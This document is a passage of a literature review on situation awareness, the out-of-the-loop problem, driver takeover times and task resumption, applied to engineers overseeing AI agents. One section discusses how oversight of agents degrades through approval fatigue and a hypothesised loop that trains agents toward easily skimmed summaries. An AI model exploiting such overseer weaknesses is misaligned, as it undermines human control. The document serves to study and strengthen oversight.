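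### Air traffic controllers' ratings of their own awareness

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, relied entirely on self-report. In their first experiment, 44 new graduates in air traffic control guided five simulated aircraft to a landing. As the third aircraft approached, half of them had to answer a phone call and pass on a message, which took about 15 seconds. After the task, everyone rated how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had available.

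Zhou and colleagues combined the ratings as follows:

awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

The average score was 73.2 for the interrupted group and 86.4 for the other group. This is a large difference, but a phone call could lower the score by making the task feel more demanding, even if the graduates understood the situation equally well. They also gave their ratings after the fifth aircraft had landed, so the scores don't show how long any loss of awareness lasted.

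The second experiment compared types of interruption in four groups of 20 graduates. The main task was either the radar display or a spoken exchange with a pilot. The interruption was either the phone call or a picture in which the graduates had to find hidden heads.

| Main task | Interrupted by phone call | Interrupted by picture |
|---|---|---|
| Radar display | 72.3 | 50.3 |
| Conversation with pilot | 66.5 | 74.5 |

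Situation awareness ratings were lower when the interruption used the same sense as the main task, and lowest when both were visual. Zhou and colleagues suggest that seeing and hearing draw on partly separate supplies of attention. But finding hidden heads and taking a phone call differ in more than the sense they use. The experiment also had no uninterrupted group, so although it shows which combinations received lower ratings, it can't show how much each interruption reduced awareness.

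If the finding holds for actual awareness, an engineer watching a screen would lose less by taking a call than by reading another team's dashboard. The ship simulation is a reason for caution, because students there defended the ship less well in interrupted scenarios but rated their mental load no higher afterward. Ratings are particularly unlikely to reveal missed changes, since people cannot account for an event they don't know has happened.

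## How supervising automation leaves people slower to diagnose a failure

People who have been supervising an automated process are often worse at taking over when it fails than people who were doing the work themselves. Human factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. For example, an engineer might launch an AI agent on Monday and barely look at it afterwards. Unlike someone returning from an interruption, she has no half-finished step to recall when it goes wrong, because the agent was taking all the steps.

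In a slide presentation on automation, Endsley distinguishes detecting that a system has failed from understanding what state it is in. A page can alert the engineer to the failure, but she still has to work out what the agent has done and why, and her week of passive supervision makes that slower.

### An expert system that fails

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris reported the classic experiment in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car, most of them with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules. Endsley and Kiris tested five ways of dividing the work between person and program.

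| Level of automation | The program | The person |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Does nothing | Decides and acts |
| Decision support | Suggests a decision | Decides and acts |
| Consensual | Decides, and acts if the person agrees | Agrees or refuses |
| Monitored | Decides and acts unless the person objects | Can veto |
| Full automation | Decides and acts | Watches |

The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it. People who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding by hand all along. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm.

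Endsley and Kiris also questioned participants about the situation. Under automation, participants still perceived the information in front of them (level 1 awareness), even when they had only been watching, but they understood less of what it meant for the journey (level 2 awareness). The decline in understanding was greatest under full automation.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause of this pattern was a shift from active to passive processing. The pattern counts against the simplest explanation, that people stop looking once a machine is doing the work. With passive processing, people can see information without working out what it means for the task. Someone who has to choose a route must relate each piece of information to the choice, while someone watching a program choose doesn't have to. Similarly, the engineer may remember from a status update that her agent installed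 a network tool on Tuesday. But she never asked why its task needed one, so she has to start working that out when the page arrives on Thursday.

People under full automation were less aware, but they may also have decided more slowly because they had just spent the session making no decisions and were out of practice. The experiment compared groups on one small task, so it supports a claim about who is slower but can't be used to estimate how many seconds to add to an approver's reorientation time.

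### Five proposed causes

Researchers have proposed several causes for slower diagnosis, and not all of them affect the same stage between the page and the decision.

People may pay less attention to an automated process. In Hancock (2014), *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance*, twelve professional pilots flew a simulation in which they had to track, monitor and find targets. A computer did none, some or all of the targeting, and the pilots always did the other two jobs by hand. They responded faster on the monitoring job when the computer did part of the targeting than when it did all of it, although full automation left them with less to do. Evidently, people with less to do don't automatically put the spare attention into monitoring. Inattention mostly delays noticing a failure, but it also lengthens reorientation, since the engineer has to look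 up afterwards whatever she didn't look at during the week.

Passive processing is the most direct cause of longer reorientation. The person has the facts but has not connected them, and diagnosis consists mostly of making those connections.

When people do a job by hand, they see the result of each action as they take it. Automation often removes or hides this feedback, which is a fault in the system rather than the person. One of Endsley's examples is an Airbus A320 that crashed on its approach to Strasbourg in 1992. The crew may have set a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. People who can't see which mode a system is in take longer to diagnose a failure, however carefully they have been watching.

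One remedy is to make automation show what it is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that this helped when the automation controlled individual plant components. A third experiment did not find this benefit for automation that carried out whole procedures, and they warn against assuming that the principle extends to agent-like automation. An AI agent is much closer to the second kind, and an engineer may not be able to work out its goal from a complete list of its actions.

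Before an alert, misplaced trust makes people slower to notice a failure. After the alert, it can make them decide faster, because a supervisor who trusts the agent accepts its account of events and stops investigating. She then makes an early but wrong decision, so response times alone would overstate her performance.

Loss of skill slows reorientation when it affects a person's ability to interpret the evidence. She will take longer to understand the situation and may never understand it. If she has only lost skill at carrying out a procedure, she will reorient just as quickly but act clumsily afterward.

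| Cause | Effect on reorientation time | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Less attention | Longer, because there is more to look up | Worse if she overlooks the gaps |
| Passive processing | Longer | Worse only if she decides before catching up |
| Missing feedback | Longer, sometimes without limit | Worse if the display misleads her |
| Misplaced trust | Often shorter | Worse |
| Loss of practical skill | None | Sound choice, badly carried out |
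| Loss of diagnostic skill | Longer | Worse |

This division follows from how each cause is supposed to work. Endsley and Kiris's results directly support only the row on passive processing. More time helps an approver with the first two causes but does little about misplaced trust.

### Whether more automation makes recovery harder

If passivity is the cause, people should recover worse from a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller the tree, the harder it falls. The idea also holds that more automation improves performance and reduces workload as long as it works.

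Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, summarise the main evidence, a meta-analysis that several of them published in 2014. It covered 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation (DOA) on the same task. The analysis ranked each experiment's conditions from least to most automated and measured how well this ranking agreed with the ranking of the results, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation tended to go with better routine performance (average agreement 0.51), but with worse performance after the automation broke down (−0.34) and worse situation awareness (−0.29).

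The experiments behind the two negative averages disagree considerably. Only nine of the 18 measured performance after a breakdown. More automation was associated with worse recovery in five of them, almost no difference in three, and better recovery in one. Endsley and Kiris's experiment showed one of the steepest declines, so readers who know only that study will expect a more consistent effect than the literature supports. For situation awareness, five of 11 experiments found a decline and two found an improvement.

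One of those improvements comes from Endsley's later work with David Kaber. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people performed a changing control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. They recovered less well from the failures when the computer had been carrying out the actions. But their awareness was higher and their workload lower when the computer chose between the options. Perhaps people who didn't have to choose had more attention left for following events.

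That result is hard to reconcile with another finding of the meta-analysis, that the harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from helping people analyse information to selecting an action for them. The two findings can't both hold as general rules, and it would be premature to base a design rule on either. An AI agent gathers information, interprets it, chooses and acts, so its supervisor is exposed to the problem under either finding.

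### The control-room studies

Most experiments in the meta-analysis used simple tasks, and few used people who did the job for a living. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning therefore looked for the trade-off among expert operators doing realistic work in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019).

Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three levels of help from a computerised procedure system. In the failure scenario, a valve did not close. Crews with more automation handled the failure no worse than the others, and they scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model is of little use to designers of complex systems.

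Jamieson and Skraaning had doubted level of automation modelling for some time. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describes four studies that led to their disillusionment, with simulator experiments going back to 1997 as background. They also give a theoretical reason in a reply to Kaber. They hold that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. If so, researchers can't deduce how an operator will perform in a power plant from how students performed on a simpler task, however many student experiments they combine.

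Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulator study did not test the lumberjack effect, mainly because the valve broke while the procedure system kept working. The effect concerns automation that breaks down or gives wrong advice. Operators who still have a good assistant have no reason to handle a broken valve worse than operators without one, and might well handle it better.

They also object to the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew which readings mattered in a given state of the plant. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The study also didn't measure routine performance to compare with performance during the failure, and eight crews per condition may have been too few to detect a difference.

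Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance showed no such trend, while Wickens and colleagues think the ratings deserved more. Jamieson and Skraaning seem to have the better case, because self-ratings are a poor guide to awareness and it would be odd to trust them only when they support the theory.

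The objection about what failed is much stronger, and under it both sides could be right about their own data. More automation may leave people worse off when the automation itself fails, but no worse off when something else fails and the automation keeps helping. *Impact of Automation* (Balfe et al.), a study of another complex control setting, fits this reading. It found that people reported less workload with more automation in both disrupted and normal periods, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation.

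Expertise could also explain part of the difference. Nuclear operators train for failures and work in crews, so they have a detailed understanding of the plant that a few hours of passive monitoring won't erase. A student who first saw the task that morning knows only what she learned during the session. Nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle this, which would give expert crews an assistant that itself fails and ask them about the current state of the plant. Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

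An AI incident can put the engineer in both positions at once. The agent she relied on has gone wrong, so the lumberjack effect should apply. But if the monitoring software that paged her is separate from the agent and still works, she has something like the procedure system in the control room. She is worse off if she depends on the misbehaving agent to tell her what happened.

### Questions that keep supervisors engaged

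If passive watching is the problem, supervisors might stay better prepared when something makes them think. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) tested this idea with a simplified air traffic simulation. Their eight participants were staff and students of an aerospace faculty who had taken part in similar studies before, and none was a professional controller.

The participants watched an automated system guide about a dozen aircraft at a time through a sector. Roughly every 100 seconds, a yes-or-no question appeared beside the radar display, and they had 30 seconds to answer it. Researchers use such questions to measure awareness, but here they were meant to direct attention. In some runs the questions concerned levels 1 and 2 of situation awareness, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy one. In others they concerned levels 2 and 3, such as whether one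 aircraft would have to overtake another to avoid a conflict with a third.

After either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, an alarm sounded, the automation and the questions stopped, and the participants had to direct the traffic themselves. They rated their workload every two minutes. Their ratings jumped after the failure, but less when they had been answering the higher-level questions, and this benefit was clearest after 29 minutes of supervision.

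However, they did not control the traffic any better. The type of question made no reliable difference to how far apart they kept the aircraft, how long the collision alert was active or how many commands they gave. Kim and colleagues suggest that the questions built knowledge but gave no practice in controlling aircraft, which would fit the distinction between awareness and practical skill.

Harder questions had an effect that easier ones did not, but the experiment had no condition without questions, so it is unclear whether asking either kind is better than asking none. The alarm announced the failure, so participants did not have to detect it, and Kim and colleagues did not time how long they took to understand the traffic. A smaller jump in workload might mean that participants reoriented sooner, or only that the change felt less abrupt.

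Kim and colleagues doubt that the tool belongs in a working control room, because it distracts people from the traffic, and they suggest using it in training. Participants who had experienced an early failure found the questions more useful but also more annoying. An engineer responsible for several agents would probably react the same way to a quiz every two minutes.

### The same argument applied to AI agents

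Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents has the same effect that earlier researchers found in automated cockpits and control rooms. Their position paper reports no new experiment and draws heavily on older automation research, along with recent studies of people using AI and workers' accounts of their own experience.

Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", building on Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983). Bainbridge observed that the more a system can do, the fewer chances its operator has to practise and to follow events, yet the operator has to step in when the system can't cope.

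They think agents make the problem worse in two ways. An agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people are normally behind. It also keeps asking for permission, and after enough harmless requests people stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. An approver in this state consents to actions all day but is about as far out of the loop as someone who only watches. This differs from Endsley and Kiris's consensual level, where asking for agreement was supposed to keep people involved.

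They also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on its users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next approver less careful. Each step is plausible, but the whole loop is a hypothesis.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to whether they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that she has to authorise as a plan unfolds. They also argue that better explanations and logs would help but not solve the problem, because people rarely read them in depth and no interface cures the fatigue of a long session. Skraaning and Jamieson give this second argument some independent support, since they did not find that the benefits of transparency extended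 to automation that runs procedures.

The argument covers two kinds of loss. An engineer can lose awareness of a particular run, which she can recover by reading and asking questions once she is paged. She can also gradually lose the skill to judge what she reads, which no amount of time during an incident will restore. The older experiments mostly lasted hours or less, so they are better evidence for the first loss than for the second. For skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues rely on newer studies of sustained AI use, but these did not time anyone diagnosing a failed agent. Developers who supervise coding agents are the nearest group researchers have observed.

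Some proposed remedies resemble the air traffic questions. At a high-stakes moment, the interface might ask an approver what evidence would change her mind, or have her record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Kim and colleagues' results only weakly support such prompts, though a question asked at the moment of decision is more likely to affect it than one asked twenty minutes earlier.

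Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, which would measure her attention without relying on her own opinion of it. They also propose regular practice without AI assistance to maintain skill, and rotating people between tasks to reduce fatigue. They do not discuss the time people need to reorient after rotating. A supervisor who has just come on shift is more alert than the one she replaced but knows less about the run, and if she is paged in her first few minutes, she is almost a newcomer to it.

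## How drivers rebuild a picture of the road, and why they act before it is complete

A driver who lets the car drive itself drops out of the loop, like other supervisors of automation. Researchers can time how soon the driver acts after the car asks for help and, in separate experiments, test how much people know about a stretch of road after looking at it for a set number of seconds. The results suggest that many drivers take control before they have a complete picture of the road, especially of what the other vehicles are about to do.

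### What people know after a few seconds of looking

In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter had 34 participants from an engineering university watch 24 animated traffic clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Each clip showed a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat of a car in the middle lane, with mirrors and four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the other cars on a plan of the road from memory and marked each one as slower than their own car, faster or equally fast.

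They learned some things much sooner than others:

| What participants had to know | When more viewing time stopped helping reliably |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | 7 seconds |
| Where each car was | 12 seconds |
| Whether each car was faster or slower | Still improving between 12 and 20 seconds |

Scenes differ in difficulty, so Lu and colleagues made a shorter and a longer version of each one, both ending at the same moment. Participants judged speeds better in the longer version of 23 of the 24 scenes.

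Eye movements may explain why drivers work out the speed of other cars last. In the first few seconds, participants looked about equally at the road ahead and the mirrors. Later they looked at the mirrors less and the road more. Lu and colleagues think people first find out where the cars are, and only then have time to follow individual cars and see how they move.

Participants probably spent part of the 20 seconds waiting for differences in speed to become visible, rather than thinking. Some cars were only 1.25 metres per second faster or slower than the participant's own car, so they gained or lost less than 4 metres in 3 seconds and 25 metres in 20 seconds. With larger differences in speed, participants would presumably have needed less time.

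Speed matters because a driver who knows a car's position and speed can predict where it will be next, which is level 3 of situation awareness (projection). However, participants did not have to predict anything, so the experiment measured only an input to projection.

Lu and colleagues think drivers on real roads may need longer than the times they measured. Their participants had no other task to put down, knew a test was coming and saw only cars that kept their lane and speed. But some participants may have forgotten cars while they were placing the others, which would make awareness seem to develop more slowly than it did.

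Participants who said they had enough time did not place the cars reliably better than those who said they did not. In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key once they felt they could safely take over. They generally found 12 seconds sufficient, but in the main experiment people's judgments of speed were still improving beyond 12 seconds.

### Looking for hazards that have not appeared yet

A driver can know where every car is and still overlook a parked van that might hide a pedestrian. Researchers call this kind of threat a latent hazard, meaning one whose warning signs are visible before any danger appears. Drivers who look towards a latent hazard have probably understood something about the road, so these glances are better evidence of understanding than most other eye-tracking measures.

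In *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, Samuel, Borowsky and colleagues (2016) used a simulator to test how long drivers need to regain awareness of the road. Drivers did a task inside the car for more than a minute without looking up, then had to resume control 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a latent hazard. Another group, which drove throughout, detected nearly 40% more hazards than the group given 4 seconds. According to Lu, Coster and de Winter, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to do as well as the group that drove throughout.

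*Take over!* (Lu, Happee and de Winter, 2020) cites another simulator experiment in which more notice also helped. Fifty people played a game on a tablet while the car drove, then had either 4 or 6 seconds before they had to drive past a latent hazard. Those given 4 seconds looked at 29% of the hazards, and those given 6 seconds looked at 47%, so even with the extra time drivers missed more than half. The experiment had no group that drove throughout, so we can't tell how many hazards these people would normally have missed.

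### When the danger is obvious

Lu, Happee and de Winter ran an experiment to test whether an obvious threat makes people more or less aware of the traffic. A threat gives the scene meaning, which might help people remember it, but the threat might also draw their attention away from everything else.

The data came from 32 people who watched clips of up to 20 seconds. In some clips, the car ahead braked to a standstill, and by the end it was too close for braking to prevent a crash. Participants had five seconds to choose whether to steer left, steer right, brake or do nothing. They then rated the danger and rebuilt the scene as in the 2017 experiment.

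The threat made little difference to what people knew if they had at least three seconds to watch. After one second, they placed the cars less accurately when there was a threat. Only 10% were looking at the rear-view mirror when those clips ended, compared with 48% when there was no threat. Lu and colleagues compare this to how witnesses to a crime stare at the weapon and miss the rest of the scene.

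In clips of three to nine seconds, participants made the right decision about 95% of the time when there was no threat and 75–80% of the time when there was one. Having more time barely helped them choose an escape route, presumably because the cars blocking the other lanes became a problem only at the end of the clip.

Participants who judged speeds more accurately also tended to make better decisions (speed errors and correct decisions correlated at −0.43). Knowing how many cars there were, or where they were, was almost unrelated to deciding well. This is tentative with 32 people, but it suggests that speed, which people learn last, may be what they most need to know for the decision.

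Some participants decided correctly without being able to report why. When a car blocked the left lane and the right lane was free, participants correctly steered right 90 times, but in 31% of these cases they did not then place a car close by in the left lane. Lu and colleagues describe this as a disconnect between awareness and decision-making.

The wrong answers make it unlikely that these people guessed. Only four decisions in these scenes would have sent the car left. In the mirror-image scenes, nearly half of the 99 correct decisions came from people who did not place the blocking car nearby, yet nobody steered into it. Most of them had probably seen the car and responded to it, then forgotten it or placed it too far away when they rebuilt the scene.

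Any test that relies on what people can report has this limitation, because a driver may know something just long enough to act on it and be unable to report it later. The problem should be smaller for an engineer, who has minutes to decide and can write down her reasons, but an interviewer who questions her the next morning could still underestimate what she knew.

### Taking control before checking the mirrors

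The clip experiments measured what people could know after a given time, without making them drive. In *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath timed each step of taking over a simulated car. They split 60 participants, aged 20 to 76, into four groups on a simulated German motorway. One group drove manually, one watched the automated car drive, one read articles on a tablet and one played Tetris. Every few minutes, the automated car reached a situation it could not handle and prompted the driver to take over.

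The Tetris players were the most distracted. The table gives the time by which 90% of them had done each thing.

| Reaction | Time after the request |
|---|---|
| First look at the road | 3–4 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 seconds |
| Automation switched off | 7–8 seconds |
| First look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 seconds |

Many of these drivers had evidently taken control of the car before they had checked what was behind them or how fast they were going. However, the times come from separate distributions, so the gap between the last two rows does not describe any one driver. A first look at a mirror is also only the beginning of perception.

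Automation was only part of the reason the checks came late. Manual drivers warned at the same point checked the mirror and speedometer at most five seconds sooner. They too must have needed at least seven seconds, although they had been watching the road all along. Apparently, people don't check their mirrors as soon as they hear a warning, whatever they were doing before.

Taking control early did not obviously make the drive more dangerous. Some drivers crashed or nearly crashed after taking over from the automation, but manual drivers did so about as often. Those who had used the automation braked just as promptly in critical situations and kept as much distance from the car in front. The most distracted drivers went somewhat slower, which suggests that they knew their picture of the road was incomplete and allowed for it.

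Kuehn and colleagues recommend giving drivers more than eight seconds to take over, so that at least 90% can react correctly. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 267 metres in eight seconds. That time matches how long drivers took to switch off the automation, but a car designed around it could hand over control before many distracted drivers had looked in a mirror. Kuehn and colleagues warn that takeover time alone can't measure the quality of a takeover.

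### British drivers and the ten-second rule

The United Nations rule on automated lane keeping gives drivers ten seconds to take control but sets no separate standard for understanding the situation. The first approved system works only on motorways, at up to 37 miles per hour. When it signals the driver to take over, the car must stop anything playing on its built-in screens.

The Department for Transport wanted to know what people could safely do during automated driving if they might have to take over this quickly. Its study tested 97 people in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University, and analysed data from 87 of them. They watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn or did nothing. After two to four minutes, the car prompted them to take over because it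 was approaching roadworks or congestion had cleared.

The researchers told participants to take control as soon as they felt ready and safe, but did not mention the ten-second rule. They allowed 30 seconds. Average takeover times were shortest, at about 3 seconds, when participants had nothing else to do. They were longest after participants had been playing on the handheld phone, at 4.6 seconds at UCL and 5.3 at Loughborough. The quickest participant took 0.7 seconds and the slowest, who had been reading a magazine, took 24.4.

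Many people began driving before they had properly stopped what they were doing. At UCL, participants fully put aside the handheld phone in only 12% of drives and the film in 16%. Participants at both sites put the magazine away in at least 90% of drives. Some drove with a pen or cup in one hand, and others kept eating.

The UCL researchers counted a phone as fully put aside only if the participant had also stopped the Tetris game. Nearly nine in ten participants did not meet that standard, but many of them had stopped playing and left the phone on the passenger seat with the game's music on because they couldn't turn it off. The phone still distracted them, and many looked back at it or tried again to stop the game while driving. The rule about the car's own screens would not have helped, since the game was on a separate phone.

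At Loughborough, participants fully put the same phone aside in 83% of drives. This may be because the two sites handed over control differently. Drivers at UCL only had to touch the pedals or the wheel, while those at Loughborough had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control. Having to say they were ready may have prompted people to put the phone away first. This is weak evidence, because the simulators also differed and only 24 of the participants were at Loughborough.

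The handheld phone had the slowest mean takeover time at both sites, so the Department's averages do not support the link its summary makes between unfinished phone use and quicker takeovers. People were slow to leave the game and still did not leave it completely.

The researchers timed how long participants took to adopt a suitable speed, to judge whether they understood the reason for the request. Drivers should have slowed down for the roadworks and sped up with the traffic when the congestion cleared. After the congestion, those who had been using either phone took longer to reach the speed of the surrounding traffic, even though timing started only once they had taken control. Some of that delay could reflect cautious driving, but it also fits with drivers being late to understand what had changed.

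Participants rarely checked their mirrors. They looked mostly at the road and the speedometer, and some looked at the car's display. The Department suggests that participants may not have known where to find the information they needed, and recommends a display that explains why the car is asking for help. Both scenarios tested a change of speed rather than a change of lane, so participants had less reason to use their mirrors.

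### Steadying the car after taking over

Drivers may still have trouble controlling the car for some time after they take over. Pampel, Large and colleagues studied the first minute of manual driving in *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, using a simulator and 16 participants. The car drove itself at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, which cleared just before the handover. It gave either 5 or 50 seconds' notice before handing over control. Participants could not take over early, so the experiment could measure the effect of the notice separately from the effect of when each driver chose to take over.

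Drivers with 50 seconds' notice sped up sooner. They averaged 63.9 miles per hour over the first minute, compared with 60.7 after the short notice, though the difference had almost disappeared by the end of that minute. Pampel and colleagues take this as a sign that the longer notice gave drivers time to understand that the congestion had ended. Higher speed alone is not good evidence of awareness, but speeding up was appropriate here because the road was open.

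The steering results were less expected. Half the drives included a game of Tetris, and the drivers without the game had trouble holding their position in the lane. After the short notice, they took up to 25 seconds to settle. Pampel and colleagues suggest that the game kept the other drivers alert. Alternatively, drivers with nothing to do may have been turning the wheel to try to switch off the automation. Pampel and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Merat and others in which drivers took up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car.

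These times do not measure how long drivers need to understand the road. A driver may know what the traffic is doing and still oversteer for a few seconds because the wheel feels unfamiliar.

### How much time drivers take and how much they need

In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles to find out how much notice an automated car should give before the driver must take over. They define takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first conscious input, which researchers usually identify as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. They exclude studies that measure only until a hand touches the wheel, because that can be a reflex.

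In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds. The test drivers were probably already watching the road in many of these takeovers, whereas researchers often distract their participants on purpose.

Drivers take longer in dense traffic and usually after demanding tasks. In one comparison that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were slower in one experiment but not in another.

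Most takeover times are short but a few are very long, so the average doesn't show how long the slowest drivers need. In the Department for Transport study, participants at UCL who had been playing on a handheld phone took 4.58 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 3.18. If these times follow a right-skewed log-normal distribution, the median would be 3.8 seconds. The actual median was 3.7, so the assumption seems reasonable. Under that assumption, about 6% of drivers would need more than ten seconds, which is over twice the average.

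Takeover time also depends on how much time people think they have. Liang and colleagues list an experiment by Wu and others in which drivers had four different amounts of notice:

| Notice given | Mean takeover time | Time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 2.98 seconds | 4.02 seconds |
| 11 seconds | 3.47 seconds | 7.53 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 3.08 seconds | 11.92 seconds |

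Drivers given three seconds' notice acted about a second sooner than those given seven. Less notice alone can't have made them understand the road faster, so they must have moved faster or looked at less before acting. In a 2025 preprint of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint called it "rush control" when drivers respond before they have finished perceiving, understanding and predicting. Notice beyond seven seconds barely changed when drivers acted, which suggests that most were not waiting for a complete picture.

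Liang and colleagues argue that a car should predict how long its driver will take and then add a margin:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer allows for errors in the prediction and gives the driver time to steady the car and carry out a manoeuvre. Experimenters have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. Where Liang and colleagues could calculate both parts, takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer averaged 6.00 seconds, so less than a third of the time a driver needs comes before the first action.

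In the clip experiment, people could count the cars within the total of 8.65 seconds, but they needed longer to judge speeds as well as they could. Most of the recommendations are based on how well people drove rather than what they knew. Experiments often give drivers seven seconds, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves them with poor situation awareness and that most real drivers may need longer.

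They think results follow an inverted U, improving as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time but getting worse when it becomes unnecessarily long. For example, a driver who receives a very early request may dismiss it as a false alarm. They have not fitted a curve to data, and it is uncertain how much notice is too much. In one experiment they cite, older people preferred 45 seconds of notice to 15, and the drivers in Pampel and colleagues' simulator seem to have benefited from 50.

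A fixed limit such as ten seconds can't suit every driver and every road. A car would have to predict the driver's needs before it sends the request, using information such as traffic density and where the driver is looking. Liang and colleagues consider this promising, but researchers don't yet know how large the buffer should be for a given driver and situation.

### From the driver to the approver

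Approvers, like drivers, can respond quickly without understanding the situation. If a company shortened the deadline for answering a page, its engineers would probably respond faster, as Wu's drivers did, but they would have less time to find out what the agent is doing.

An engineer probably learns about an agent's activity in the same order as a driver learns about the road. She can soon list the machines the agent has contacted, but she needs longer to see a direction in its actions and predict where it will go next. If she decides as soon as she has the list, she won't yet have that prediction, and whether she should stop the agent or let it run depends heavily on it.

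The number of seconds drivers need does not carry over to the engineer. She has to find the right records first, and she may never have seen an agent behave this way, whereas a driver has seen thousands of similar roads. Drivers also practise steering and braking every time they drive, but an engineer might stop a live evaluation only a few times in her career. Remote operators who join a drive midway are probably a closer comparison, because they lack some of the driver's advantages.

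An engineer has one advantage over the driver because logs preserve the agent's earlier actions. She can see where the agent is heading without waiting for it to act again, if the logs are complete and she can read them quickly enough. A driver who looks up at the road has to watch a car for several seconds to see how fast it is moving, because its earlier positions are no longer visible.

Acting early also has different consequences for drivers and approvers. A driver who takes the wheel after four seconds can slow down, keep looking and correct the steering, which may be why Kuehn's distracted drivers did not crash noticeably more often than the others. An approver who consents to an irreversible action cannot correct it as she learns more. If she has to act within seconds, her closest equivalent to slowing down is a pause that does no damage.

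## Returning to programming and office work after minutes or hours

A programmer who returns to half-finished code sees only one screenful of it. The screen doesn't show how those lines affect the rest of the program, or why she rejected the obvious fix an hour ago. A driver who looks up from a phone, by contrast, can see most of what matters through the windscreen. An engineer who opens an AI agent's logs has the same difficulty as the programmer, so studies of programmers and office workers ought to be a better guide to her reorientation time than studies of drivers. However, most of the times reported in those studies measure something other than reorientation.

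### Where the 23-minute figure comes from

The often-quoted figure of about 23 minutes to regain concentration after an interruption comes from Gloria Mark, a researcher at the University of California, Irvine, who follows office workers and times what they do. She told Gallup that people who returned to interrupted work on the same day did so after 23 minutes and 15 seconds on average. The interviewer had asked how long it takes to get back to work, which could mean either the time until someone returns to a task or the time they then need to get back into it.

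Mark's field studies measured how long people took to return to interrupted work. For *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), a researcher shadowed 24 managers, analysts and software developers for about three days each, timing every change of activity to the second. The study grouped these activities into "working spheres", such as fixing a problem with one client's software. People resumed 77.2% of their interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds and work in an average of 2.26 other spheres.

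The measured time therefore ran from when a person left a task to when she came back to it. Most of the effort of reorienting would come after that. A rough calculation supports this reading. People spent an average of 11 minutes and 4 seconds in a working sphere before switching, so 2.26 working spheres would take about 25 minutes, nearly the whole absence.

The interview figure is slightly lower, probably because it comes from a larger sample. Mark told Gallup about 36 workers who each dealt with 12.2 working spheres a day and switched every 10 minutes and 29 seconds. González and Mark (2005) report the same numbers in *Managing Currents of Work* for 36 workers, 24 from the company in the other study and 12 from a second company.

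Neither average describes a typical absence well. In the study of 24 workers, the standard deviation was 54 minutes and 48 seconds, more than twice the mean, so there must have been many short absences and a few very long ones. If their lengths followed a log-normal distribution, half would have been shorter than about 11 minutes.

| Work that people resumed on the same day | Average time away |
|---|---|
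| All of it | 25 min 26 s |
| Someone or something else had interrupted them | 22 min 37 s |
| They had interrupted themselves | 29 min 1 s |
| They returned without a prompt | 21 min 28 s |
| A call or a colleague prompted them to return | 61 min 37 s |

A colleague is more likely to ask about work that someone has already neglected for an hour, so the last two rows don't show that prompts slow people down. The rows do suggest that an engineer who has drifted away from an agent's run might stay away a long time if nothing prompts her to return. How long she is away affects how much she will have to catch up on, but it doesn't show how long catching up will take.

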